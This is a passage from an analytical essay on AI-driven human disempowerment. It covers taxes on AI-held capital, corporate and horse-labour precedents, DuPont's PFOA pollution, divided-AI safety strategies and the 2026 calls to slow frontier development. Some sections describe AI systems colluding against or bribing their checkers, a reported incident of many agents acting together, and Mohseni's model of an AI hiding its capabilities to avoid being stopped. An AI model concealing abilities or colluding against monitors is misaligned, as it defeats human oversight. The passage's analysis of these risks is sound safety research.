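Korinek and Lockwood would instead start by taxing consumption, while humans still consume most of what the economy produces, because a constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. They estimate that replacing all current US taxes would require a rate of about 37.5%. Governments could collect much of the money through existing sales taxes, including on AI services that people buy for themselves. In a note added later, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax would be efficient if the revenue were shared equally, but they object that ownership, and the power that comes with it, would still become concentrated.

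The better choice therefore depends partly on whether the aim is to support people's incomes or to spread ownership. But neither version of a consumption tax would work in the dilution example, because the agents reinvest everything and buy nothing the tax covers. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing AI-held capital directly once AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes.

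### Taxing rent and owning shares together

A tax on rent doesn't reduce the supply of land, and Korinek and Lockwood would apply the same principle to radio frequencies, satellite orbits, unique datasets and monopoly profits. But it is hard to tell what counts as rent. High profits may be a reward for risk, and a mineral that seems fixed in supply may become more plentiful if companies are paid to look for it.

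Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, which is currently about 5% of the world's income (more if urban land is included). This is too little to maintain the human share, but it could support a high level of human income. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 5% of its income would be five times the world's income today. The tax would raise a larger share of income if land became scarcer. Governments would have to value land separately from the buildings and equipment on it, which is often difficult.

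People could also match the agents' saving by owning some capital jointly. Suppose governments put 10 of humans' 95 units into a public fund that reinvested everything. After 100 years, humans would own 67% of all wealth instead of 6.5%, without any tax on AI. But voters would have to resist spending any of the fund for the whole century. Korinek and Lockwood suggest public funds as a way to prepare for the transition, along with "Universal Basic Capital", which would give everyone shares in AI companies. A person who sold those shares to an AI agent would lose the income, so governments might need to restrict sales.

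### Why would governments keep collecting?

Trammell and Patel think that redistribution could become easier if democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also suggest that people could keep some political power because they could still cause destruction, even if they were no longer needed economically.

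The *Gradual Disempowerment* researcher replies that biological weapons mostly threaten humans, and would threaten a state less as machines took over its work. A state that feared such attacks might also prefer to have fewer people or watch them more closely.

The later a tax begins, the smaller the human share it can preserve. In the example, the 60% tax on AI returns would hold the human share at 53.5% if it began in year 50, but at only 22% if it began in year 75. By then, the agents that had to pay it would already own more than three times as much as all humans together.

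## Whether competing corporations are a precedent

Governments have long taxed and regulated organisations that are much richer than any person. Walmart employs about two million people and sells more than $600 billion of goods a year, yet it has to pay taxes and obey the law. If centuries of competition among companies haven't disempowered people, perhaps competition among AI agents won't either. But companies have unintentionally done serious harm to outsiders, and they have depended on people in ways that AI-run firms may not.

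### Who compares AI to corporations, and why

*The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* responds to the fear of an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do what it wants. It suggests that we already live with something similar. Profit-seeking companies have added a lot of value to the world, but they harm people in many important cases and are very good at meeting their own needs.

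The science fiction writer Ted Chiang drew the same comparison to argue that AI isn't the real danger. He thought Silicon Valley billionaires imagined a ruthless AI because they ran ruthless companies. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Alexander (2018) agrees that companies and AI systems can both pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people value. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. But Alexander rejects Chiang's conclusion because the resemblance is no reason to dismiss the danger from AI, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars is no reason to think that nobody will ever build such a plant.

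Hanson uses the comparison to reassure people. In *AI Risk Again*, he describes large organisations as "super-intelligences" compared with individual humans. Their leaders often enrich themselves at the expense of owners and customers, but he thinks competition between organisations keeps these losses tolerable. *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) predicts that AI will lead to something like "lawful capitalism", in which firms only rarely cheat customers or pollute.

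Hanson gives a more detailed argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Christiano. Christiano fears that as AI improves, companies will increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Hanson replies that economists have long studied what happens when people hire agents who know more than they do. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses to the people who hire them still tend to be modest. He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be worse off with cleverer ones.

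But other adults can punish an adviser who steals from a child monarch. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* adds that we can learn very little about managing an AI much more intelligent than any human from our success in managing groups of humans.

Hanson's argument also mostly concerns agents that betray the people who hired them. He accepts that AIs could save what they earn and eventually control most of the world's capital. The economist Bryan Caplan's *What the Future Holds* quotes Hanson's prediction that the tiny fraction of our descendants who aren't robots may keep a high standard of living, while most of the robots live near subsistence. So Hanson is optimistic about human living standards but expects humans' share of the world's capital to fall.

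### Two centuries of rising incomes

The Maddison Project, a group of economic historians, estimates that income per person worldwide rose more than tenfold between 1820 and 2018, after inflation. Life expectancy rose from about 30 years to over 70. Science and public health deserve much of the credit, but companies' growing power was clearly compatible with a huge improvement in most people's lives.

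Many economists also doubt that pursuing profit does much harm to outsiders. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, cite a 2022 survey of leading financial economists in which 47% said that maximising profit does not create significant negative externalities and 30% said that it does.

Workers' share of income has been less secure than the amount they earn. By the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, American workers' share of the income from nonfarm businesses averaged about 64% between 1947 and 2000 but has since fallen below 60%. Economists disagree about how much of this fall is due to automation, trade, the market power of large firms or measurement problems. *Learning more from horse employment history* notes that median real wages in the US have not risen appreciably since 1979, although that measure leaves out benefits such as employers' health insurance.

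None of this lowered the human share of income, because what didn't go to workers went to human shareholders, lenders and landlords, or to governments run by people. So we can't infer from the record of corporations what happens when the owners aren't human.

The corporate precedent also comes from a time when machines needed human operators. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) argues that whenever machines have replaced human muscles or nimble fingers, other effects on the value of human work have so far "more than offset" the loss. One reason is that somebody had to operate each new machine, which made human attention more valuable, but AI agents could operate machines instead.

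### DuPont's pollution with PFOA

Shapira and Zingales studied thousands of internal documents that DuPont, an American chemical company, had to hand over in lawsuits. For six decades, DuPont made Teflon using PFOA, a toxic chemical that builds up in human blood and doesn't break down in the environment. By 2003, DuPont's plant in West Virginia had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it.

In 1984, DuPont learned that PFOA had reached local drinking water. Its executives considered giving up the chemical or installing an incinerator to reduce the pollution, but they did neither and more than doubled production. The table shows Shapira and Zingales's estimates of what was at stake.

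| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to local people's health | At least $369 million |
| Penalties DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

The estimate of harm covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived in the most exposed area, and it leaves out damage to the environment. Even so, the estimated harm was about twenty times the cost of the incinerator, so installing one was clearly better for society.

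Buying the incinerator was not clearly better for shareholders. DuPont paid about $1.1 billion in settlements, fines and medical monitoring, but nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017. At the 1984 interest rate of 9.8%, setting aside about $100 million that year would have covered these payments. The incinerator was worth buying only if the chance of getting caught was above 19%. If the chance was 10%, the expected penalty was $10 million, about half the cost of the incinerator.

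This calculation is approximate. The $18.8 million is roughly the cost of running the incinerator forever. Running it until 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA, would have cost about $15 million, which lowers the break-even chance to 15%. But DuPont had already been polluting for more than thirty years by 1984, so an incinerator might not have saved it from every penalty, which would raise the break-even chance.

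Shapira and Zingales found no record of what odds the executives had in mind, and the documents show real uncertainty about how harmful PFOA was. They argue that the odds must have looked low because DuPont was caught only after several unlikely events:

- A family of farmers whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies.
- DuPont's staff had discussed the problem in emails without realising that a court could obtain them.
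- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill.
- The lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which helped them to win a much larger settlement.

If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%. But this probably understates DuPont's risk of being caught, because it could have happened in other ways. A different lawyer might have taken the case, or an employee might have gone to the press.

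DuPont also influenced the rules. It and other large chemical companies lobbied over the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Under that law, the regulator could not restrict chemicals already in use without evidence of a substantial risk, and the companies held most of the evidence. When DuPont found local PFOA levels above its own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150. It later hired two former senior officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency to deal with regulators.

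The case shows that a company can do great harm for decades without wanting to hurt anyone or conspiring with its rivals. It is weaker evidence about the effect of competition. Teflon was a powerful and very profitable brand, so DuPont could easily afford the incinerator. A company with many rivals and thin margins might have found it harder to pay for one. The lobbying is also an imperfect example of uncoordinated influence, since companies that compete for customers often work together to weaken regulations through trade associations, which are a loose form of coalition.

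### What has tied companies to people

Companies have needed people in several ways. The table shows how each tie has protected people and whether an AI-run firm would keep it.

| Tie | How it has protected people | Would an AI-run firm keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Staff could strike, leave or report wrongdoing | Only for work that AI and robots can't do |
| Customers | Companies had to sell things that people wanted and could afford | Yes if it sells to households, but not if it sells only to other AI-run firms |
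| Human managers | They had consciences and reputations, and could go to prison | No, unless the law requires a responsible person |
| Human owners | Profits went to people, who could replace the managers | Only if people own the firm and can tell what it is doing |
| Human courts | Judges and juries could make companies pay for harm | Yes, while people run the courts and can seize the firm's assets |
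| Slow copying | Hiring and training limited how fast a harmful business could spread | Not for software, though buildings and computers still take time |

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the automated firms lose nearly all these ties. Today's AI companies still have them, because people own and manage the companies and most of their customers are human. The corporate precedent therefore becomes less relevant as firms automate more of their work.

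DuPont's treatment of its own staff suggests that the first tie matters. When the company learned in 1981 that PFOA might cause birth defects, it moved women out of the unit that handled the chemical. It also set strict limits on employees' exposure. Yet it didn't warn the people who lived near the plant, and the memo summarising the 1984 meeting included nothing about how much exposure was safe for them. DuPont may have been more careful with its employees partly because they were more exposed or more likely to find out. But the difference in treatment is also what we would expect if companies take better care of the people they need.

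The effect can be much worse for people who have no vote and no shares. In 1621, the Dutch East India Company killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants of the Banda Islands, partly to keep its English rivals out of the nutmeg trade. The company's managers and shareholders were human, but they lived in the Netherlands and profited from the conquest.

Mohseni finds a similar pattern in biology, where partnerships between species often break down when one partner stops needing the other. Some partnerships have lasted even though one partner is much more powerful. Mitochondria, for example, the parts of our cells that release energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, which gave the host cell control over the mitochondria.

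Some of these ties have been weaker than they look. Human managers can in principle be shamed or jailed, but by the time the news about PFOA came out, the DuPont managers of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped any mention in the press. An AI that ran a company for several decades would still be there when the penalty arrived, but this would deter it only if it cared about penalties that far ahead. If it discounted future money as heavily as investors did in 1984, a large fine thirty years away would have little effect on its decisions.

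AI could also make wrongdoing easier to prove. One of DuPont's lawyers taught employees how to avoid leaving a written record of PFOA's effects, and executives had to return copies of one memo for shredding. A law could require AI agents to keep complete logs, whereas nobody can record everything that human managers say to each other. But an AI-run firm might have no employees like DuPont's doctors and lawyers, who favoured giving up PFOA in 1984.

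### How engines replaced working horses

The economist Wassily Leontief drew a more worrying comparison in 1966, between human workers and horses. The US had more than 20 million horses around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. *Learning more from horse employment history* puts the fall from the peak at 70% by 1950 and 85% by 1960. The makers of cars and tractors competed with each other, and none set out to reduce the number of horses.

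Most of the horses probably didn't die violently. In 1940, only about 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, and even at the peak the figure was below half. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, but they had little reason to breed new ones.

Until then, people who predicted the end of the horse had been wrong for centuries. A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport led people to move far more goods. Railways cut the number of daily horse-drawn coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one between 1830 and 1833. But horses also had to carry passengers and freight to and from the stations, and the number working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. This record alone would have given good reason to expect horses to prosper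 in the twentieth century too.

Comparative advantage didn't stop tractors from replacing horses. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Each acre the horse ploughs lets the tractor haul another 10 ton-miles. If that haulage earns the farmer $2 but the horse costs $3 a day to keep, he is better off without the horse. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses also needed stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time, which probably didn't get much cheaper.

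The same invention can help some workers and replace others. In *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, DeLong (2026) points out that steam engines replaced horses but made coal miners' work more valuable. Engines converted about 0.5% of the energy in coal into useful work around 1750 and about 20% by 1900. As they improved, coal became a cheaper source of power and people used far more of it. The miners prospered until oil began to replace coal.

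So far, human workers have mostly been more like the miners. US unemployment passed 10% in 1982, which seemed to bear out Leontief's warning, but the rate soon fell and has mostly stayed well below 10% since. This is good evidence against applying the comparison to earlier machines, but weaker evidence about AI that could do every human job, because employers have never been able to replace workers in every job.

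### How people differ from horses

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that AI is unlikely to replace people as engines replaced horses. He thinks engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses because they were better by about the same factor at every task. AI's advantage over people varies much more between tasks, so people and AI can specialise. He also notes that people can use new technology to produce more, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. He expects people to own the AIs and spend much of the income on things that other people make.

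The history of tractors weakens the first point. Early models were too big and clumsy to work among growing crops, and the first tractor that could do so appeared in 1924. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor. Engines became a good substitute for these animals only after decades of improvement, so AI's uneven abilities today don't show that it will always need people.

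The second point is stronger, but it holds only if people add something to what the technology could do alone. A bookkeeper with AI can do far more than a bookkeeper without it, but an employer will pay her only if she and the AI together do more than the AI by itself. Tabarrok accepts that his argument could fail if, for example, robots became about as intelligent as people without making the economy much richer, or if people spent most of their income on virtual worlds that only AI could create.

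Ownership is probably the most important difference. RethinkX, which expects robots and AI to outcompete human labour, uses the horse comparison but points out that horses had "no say and no stake" in what happened to them. If horses had owned the farms, tractors would have made them richer, because they could have rented their land to farmers with tractors and lived on the income. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson imagines roughly this kind of retirement for people.

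Horses depended instead on the people who owned them, and some owners were fond of them. The US now has between 6 and 7 million horses, roughly twice as many as in 1960, and people keep most of them for pleasure or sport. So people stayed interested in horses after they stopped needing them for work, but people still decide how many horses there are and how they live.

People's advantages over horses are also unevenly spread. Many people own little or no land or shares, so if AI made their labour worthless, they would have to rely on their votes and the generosity of others.

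## Safety strategies that rely on AI systems being divided

If AI systems seized power together, votes and other people's generosity would do little for people without property. Several safety strategies try to prevent such a takeover by keeping AI systems divided, so that they check or compete with each other. These strategies mostly address deception, cheating and attacks, but AI-run firms can displace people without any of these.

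### Drexler's competing advisers

The engineer Eric Drexler wants people to benefit from AI systems far more capable than any human without having to trust them. The danger he addresses is that such a system might give deceptive advice in pursuit of its own goals, and that the systems checking the advice might join in the deception. In AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that nobody needs to build a single all-powerful agent. He would divide large tasks as follows:

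- AI models compete to propose plans and criticise them.
- People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems.
- Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule.
- Other AI systems monitor the work and report to people.

Drexler thinks collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows, as their histories and aims diverge, and as designers restrict how they communicate. It also becomes fragile if a single defector can ruin it. Designers can use the same fixed model for each new question, with no memory of earlier questions, so that it can't build a relationship with its checkers. This would make it harder for an AI to bribe its checker, as one does in Yudkowsky's example.

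The systems need to be different as well as numerous. Suppose a plan has a hidden flaw and each critic has a 40% chance of reporting it. Five critics with independent blind spots would all miss the flaw about 8% of the time, but five copies of one model might all miss it 60% of the time, as often as a single critic would. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that many agents from a single developer had acted together in an incident that summer, so a large number of AI systems cannot be assumed to be divided.

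Drexler's proposal assumes that designers control what information each system receives and whom it can contact. It could work well under those conditions and still do nothing about displacement. Suppose an accounting firm uses this arrangement to decide whether to replace its bookkeepers. One AI adviser proposes replacing them, the others check the proposal for errors, and all of them truthfully report that the firm will lose its customers unless it automates. If 10,000 firms receive and follow the same honest advice, bookkeepers' wages fall. Good advice may even speed this up, because managers have less reason to fear that automation will go wrong.

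Drexler acknowledges that many AI risks "are not safety risks and have no technical solution". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), on his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a related worry. AI services may be better at achieving aims that are easy to measure, such as clicks or profits, than vaguer ones, such as giving users something of real value. They would then do more for companies that want profits than for people who just want to enjoy their lives.

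Competition could also weaken the step in which people choose. Drexler has argued that human oversight need not prevent fast progress in AI, but a firm that skips the human choice still saves the time it takes. The same pressure to save time leads Critch's automated chief executive to meet its board less often.

### Brin's rivals with names and addresses

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, worries that powerful AIs will cheat and prey on others, as kings and feudal lords did. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he argued that people usually imagine AIs as corporate slaves, as blobs that spread everywhere or as a single ruler, and that all three lead to disaster.

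His alternative, set out in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, is to encourage AIs to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would have a registered name and keep a core part of itself, which he calls a Soul Kernel, in a specific piece of hardware. Customers and other AIs could check this kernel and refuse to deal with any AI that didn't have one. A less capable AI would need a higher-ranked one to vouch for it.

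The AIs would then watch each other. One that exposed a rival's wrongdoing might earn more memory, processing power or physical resources. Brin thinks only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs, so this rivalry could keep working after human regulators have fallen behind. In *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'*, Brin (2026) says the incentives are meant to last "even after the corporations and governments lose control". He admits he doesn't know whether the plan will work.

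Brin's proposal depends on AIs wanting to take part. A Foresight Institute post quotes Michael Anissimov, who responded to an earlier version of the idea by saying that many possible minds might not care about such an invitation. Offering computing power as a reward partly answers this objection, since an AI with almost any goal could use more of it. But the rewards could also upset the equality Brin wants. If the best detective's resources grew by 5% a year while its rivals' stayed the same, it would have more than eleven times as much as each of them after 50 years.

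The human share of computing power also depends on where whistle-blowers' rewards come from. Suppose humans own 60 units and ten AIs own 4 each. If humans give each whistle-blower 1 of their own units, they lose their majority after ten rewards. If each reward is taken from the offender instead, the human share stays at 60%.

Brin's plan has the advantage that people don't have to define bad behaviour in advance. They could, in principle, reward AIs for reporting anything that harms people, even if it is legal. But suppose a thousand firms each rent one plot and rents double. Each firm has done only what its rivals do, and if a court punished one, another could take its plot. Officials might still learn from the reports how far rents had risen and who had gained, but the remedy would be a tax or a limit that applied to every firm. Brin treats unemployment caused by AI as a separate danger,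 with separate remedies such as a universal basic income or universal capital.

### A balance of power among many owners

Some people hope that no one will be able to dominate the world if enough companies and countries have powerful AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for one company or government to gain a decisive lead. The strategy works only if the parties stay fairly equal and would help each other against an aggressor.

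Suppose four AI-run groups own 20 units of wealth each and humans own 20. If one group attacks another, the remaining two side with the victim, so the attacker faces three times its own strength. Now suppose the groups' wealth grows by 10% a year and human wealth by 2%. After 25 years, each group has 217 units and humans have 33. An attacker would still face three times its own strength, so the groups are as safe from each other as before, but the human share of wealth has fallen from 20% to less than 4%.

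European history shows something similar. The great powers avoided a general war between 1815 and 1914, partly because each would have opposed a rival that threatened to dominate the continent. Over the same period, they took control of nearly all of Africa, and the fear that a rival would get there first made them move faster. (They sometimes coordinated too, notably at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, so this isn't a pure case of rivalry.)

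A weak party can benefit from rivalry between strong ones if each would rather leave it alone than let a competitor have it. Siam, now Thailand, remained independent partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies, though it had to give up a lot of territory. AIs might likewise let people keep a power station or a stretch of land that no AI wanted a rival to control. As in Siam's case, this could protect people's independence better than their share of land and resources.

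A balance of power can also increase the pressure to automate. If AI makes one country's factories and armed forces much more effective, its rivals have to follow or become vulnerable. Each government may automate faster than it would like, even if none ever attacks.

### What division protects against

The table shows how rival AIs might respond to different threats.

| What happens | Could rivals detect it? | Would they have a reason to stop it? |
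|---|---|---|
| An AI adviser hides a flaw in a plan | Often, if their blind spots differ | Yes, if they earn rewards for finding flaws |
| Several agents plot to seize a government | Often, if one of them reports it | Yes, if they would lose power or gain by exposing it |
| An agent tries to take a rival's power station | Yes | Yes, because they could be next |
| A firm secretly dumps waste | Sometimes | Yes, if exposing it wins them customers or a reward |
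| A firm outbids a family for its home | Yes | Usually not, because they want to do the same |
| Thousands of firms each replace their staff | Yes | Very little, because they save money the same way |

The protection in the top half of the table also helps humans keep their share. People can tax AI-run firms only while people control the government, and a successful plot by AI systems could end every such remedy at once. Rival AI systems also have their own reasons to keep property secure, and they bid for human help until they are independent enough that it is no longer worth buying.

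Division also keeps alternatives open. A hospital that discovers a dangerous fault in its AI system can switch to another developer's, provided that one exists and doesn't have the same fault. If all hospitals used the same system, they might have to choose between using a dangerous AI and using none.

Division among AIs can also give people time. If AIs need years to learn to trust each other, people can use those years to find better ways to verify what AIs want and hold them to their promises. Mohseni similarly values human leverage mainly for the time it gives people to build such tools. But displacement can continue during that time, which would leave a smaller human share for any later tax on AI-held capital to preserve.

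### Collusion and restraint fail for the same reasons

Most of the conditions that make it hard for AIs to collude against people also make it hard for companies to agree to automate more slowly. Drexler's list of these conditions includes large numbers of actors, different objectives, poor information about what others are doing, and plans that fail if anyone defects. The seven firms in the layoff model face some of the same problems.

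Suppose each developer has an independent 95% chance of keeping an agreement to slow down. The chance that all of them keep it would be 86% with three developers, but only 36% with 20. Spreading advanced AI among more developers makes it harder for one of them to dominate, but it also makes an agreement to slow down less likely to hold.

This conflict is smaller if people divide the AI systems but coordinate the companies that own them. A law could bind all 20 developers without requiring them to trust each other, and their models could still criticise each other's work. Companies may need such a law anyway, since competition authorities could object to a private agreement among rivals to delay their products.

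### When rivalry would help people

Rivalry helps people most directly when they own something that AI-run firms want. Suppose a town owns the only suitable site for a data centre, and the site is worth 100 to one firm and 90 to another. If the firms bid against each other, the town gets at least 90. If they agree not to compete, it might get only the lowest price it would accept, say 20. The firms' rivalry is then worth at least 70 to the residents, because no firm can build without their consent.

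Governments could also write rules that make firms compete to benefit people. For example, a health service could pay AI companies for each patient who recovers, instead of for each appointment. The companies would then have a reason to find better treatments, but also a reason to choose patients who would have recovered anyway. Such rules work only as well as regulators can measure the benefit, which brings back the worry that AI will be best at whatever is easiest to measure.

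Competition would be less one-sided if people had good AI agents of their own. Firms would have less reason to cheat people who could use an agent to pursue small claims cheaply. But an agent couldn't help a tenant keep a plot that was worth more to a firm than to her. It could help her find other tenants in the same position, and together they could buy land or campaign for a tax on rents.

### The 2026 calls to slow AI development

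In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies called for a way to reduce the competitive pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

Two months later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He acknowledged that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom.

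In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for an AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply only to companies with the most advanced models. They would have to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next ones, except for safety work. Amodei thinks voluntary rules aren't enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger the public.

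Anthropic has delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It has also adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. The difference shows how hard it is to slow down alone. Suppose a company develops a new model every 180 days and any wait delays the next model by its full length. Five models would take 900 days with no wait, 970 with a 14-day wait and 1,350 with a 90-day wait. A company that waited 90 days each time would finish more than a year after a rival that waited 14. The real gap would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

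Anthropic and OpenAI continued to compete by releasing frontier models after September, though both said they planned to slow down rather than stop, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top" by showing that careful companies can succeed. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

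US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that they have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build such AI first.

It is unclear how much a slowdown would help rivals abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't closely follow American ones. If US companies released their models later, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the US lead, but probably not eliminate it. The article concludes that the US may be able to regulate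 without an agreement with China. That could matter, since TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the proposals a "Cold War tactic".

Amodei's proposals would do much less about displacement than about dangerous models. The mandatory tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, but not wages or rents. Firms could keep replacing staff with models that regulators had already approved. Still, slower progress could help workers indirectly by giving investment time to keep up with automation, as in Korinek and Suh's model. It would also give governments time to introduce taxes or public funds. A tax on each automated task would reduce the pressure more directly.

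### Measuring how much AI needs people

Rules based only on capability could have a serious weakness. Mohseni argues that if people would stop a highly capable AI, even a well-aligned one may have a reason to hide what it can do. In his model, hiding is worthwhile if it costs the AI less than

(1 − η)*V*,

where *V* is the value of being allowed to continue and η is the chance that evaluators detect the concealment. If *V* is 100 and η is 0.7, the AI hides its abilities whenever doing so costs less than 30. Amodei's thresholds would also take safety into account, and evaluators inside companies might raise η.

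Mohseni recommends measuring AI's dependence on people as well as its capability. Regulators would track how much AI systems still rely on humans for labour, chips and power. They could verify some of this by visiting mines, factories and power stations, which may be harder to fake than a poor test result.

Averaging AI's self-sufficiency across inputs could be misleading. Suppose AI needs chips, electricity and repairs in fixed proportions. Without people, it could supply 20% of the chips, 70% of the electricity and 50% of the repairs it needs for full output. The average is 47%, but its independence (θ) is only 0.2, because the shortage of chips would limit it to 20% of full output. If chipmakers automated until AI could supply 90% of the chips, repairs would become the limit and θ would rise to 0.5. The highest share that rival AIs would bid for human help would then fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

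Governments would therefore need to watch the tightest bottleneck and act before it disappeared. While AI firms still needed people, governments could pass a law that would start taxing AI-held capital at a set level of independence. They could also slow the automation of the bottleneck, which competing chipmakers are unlikely to do voluntarily.
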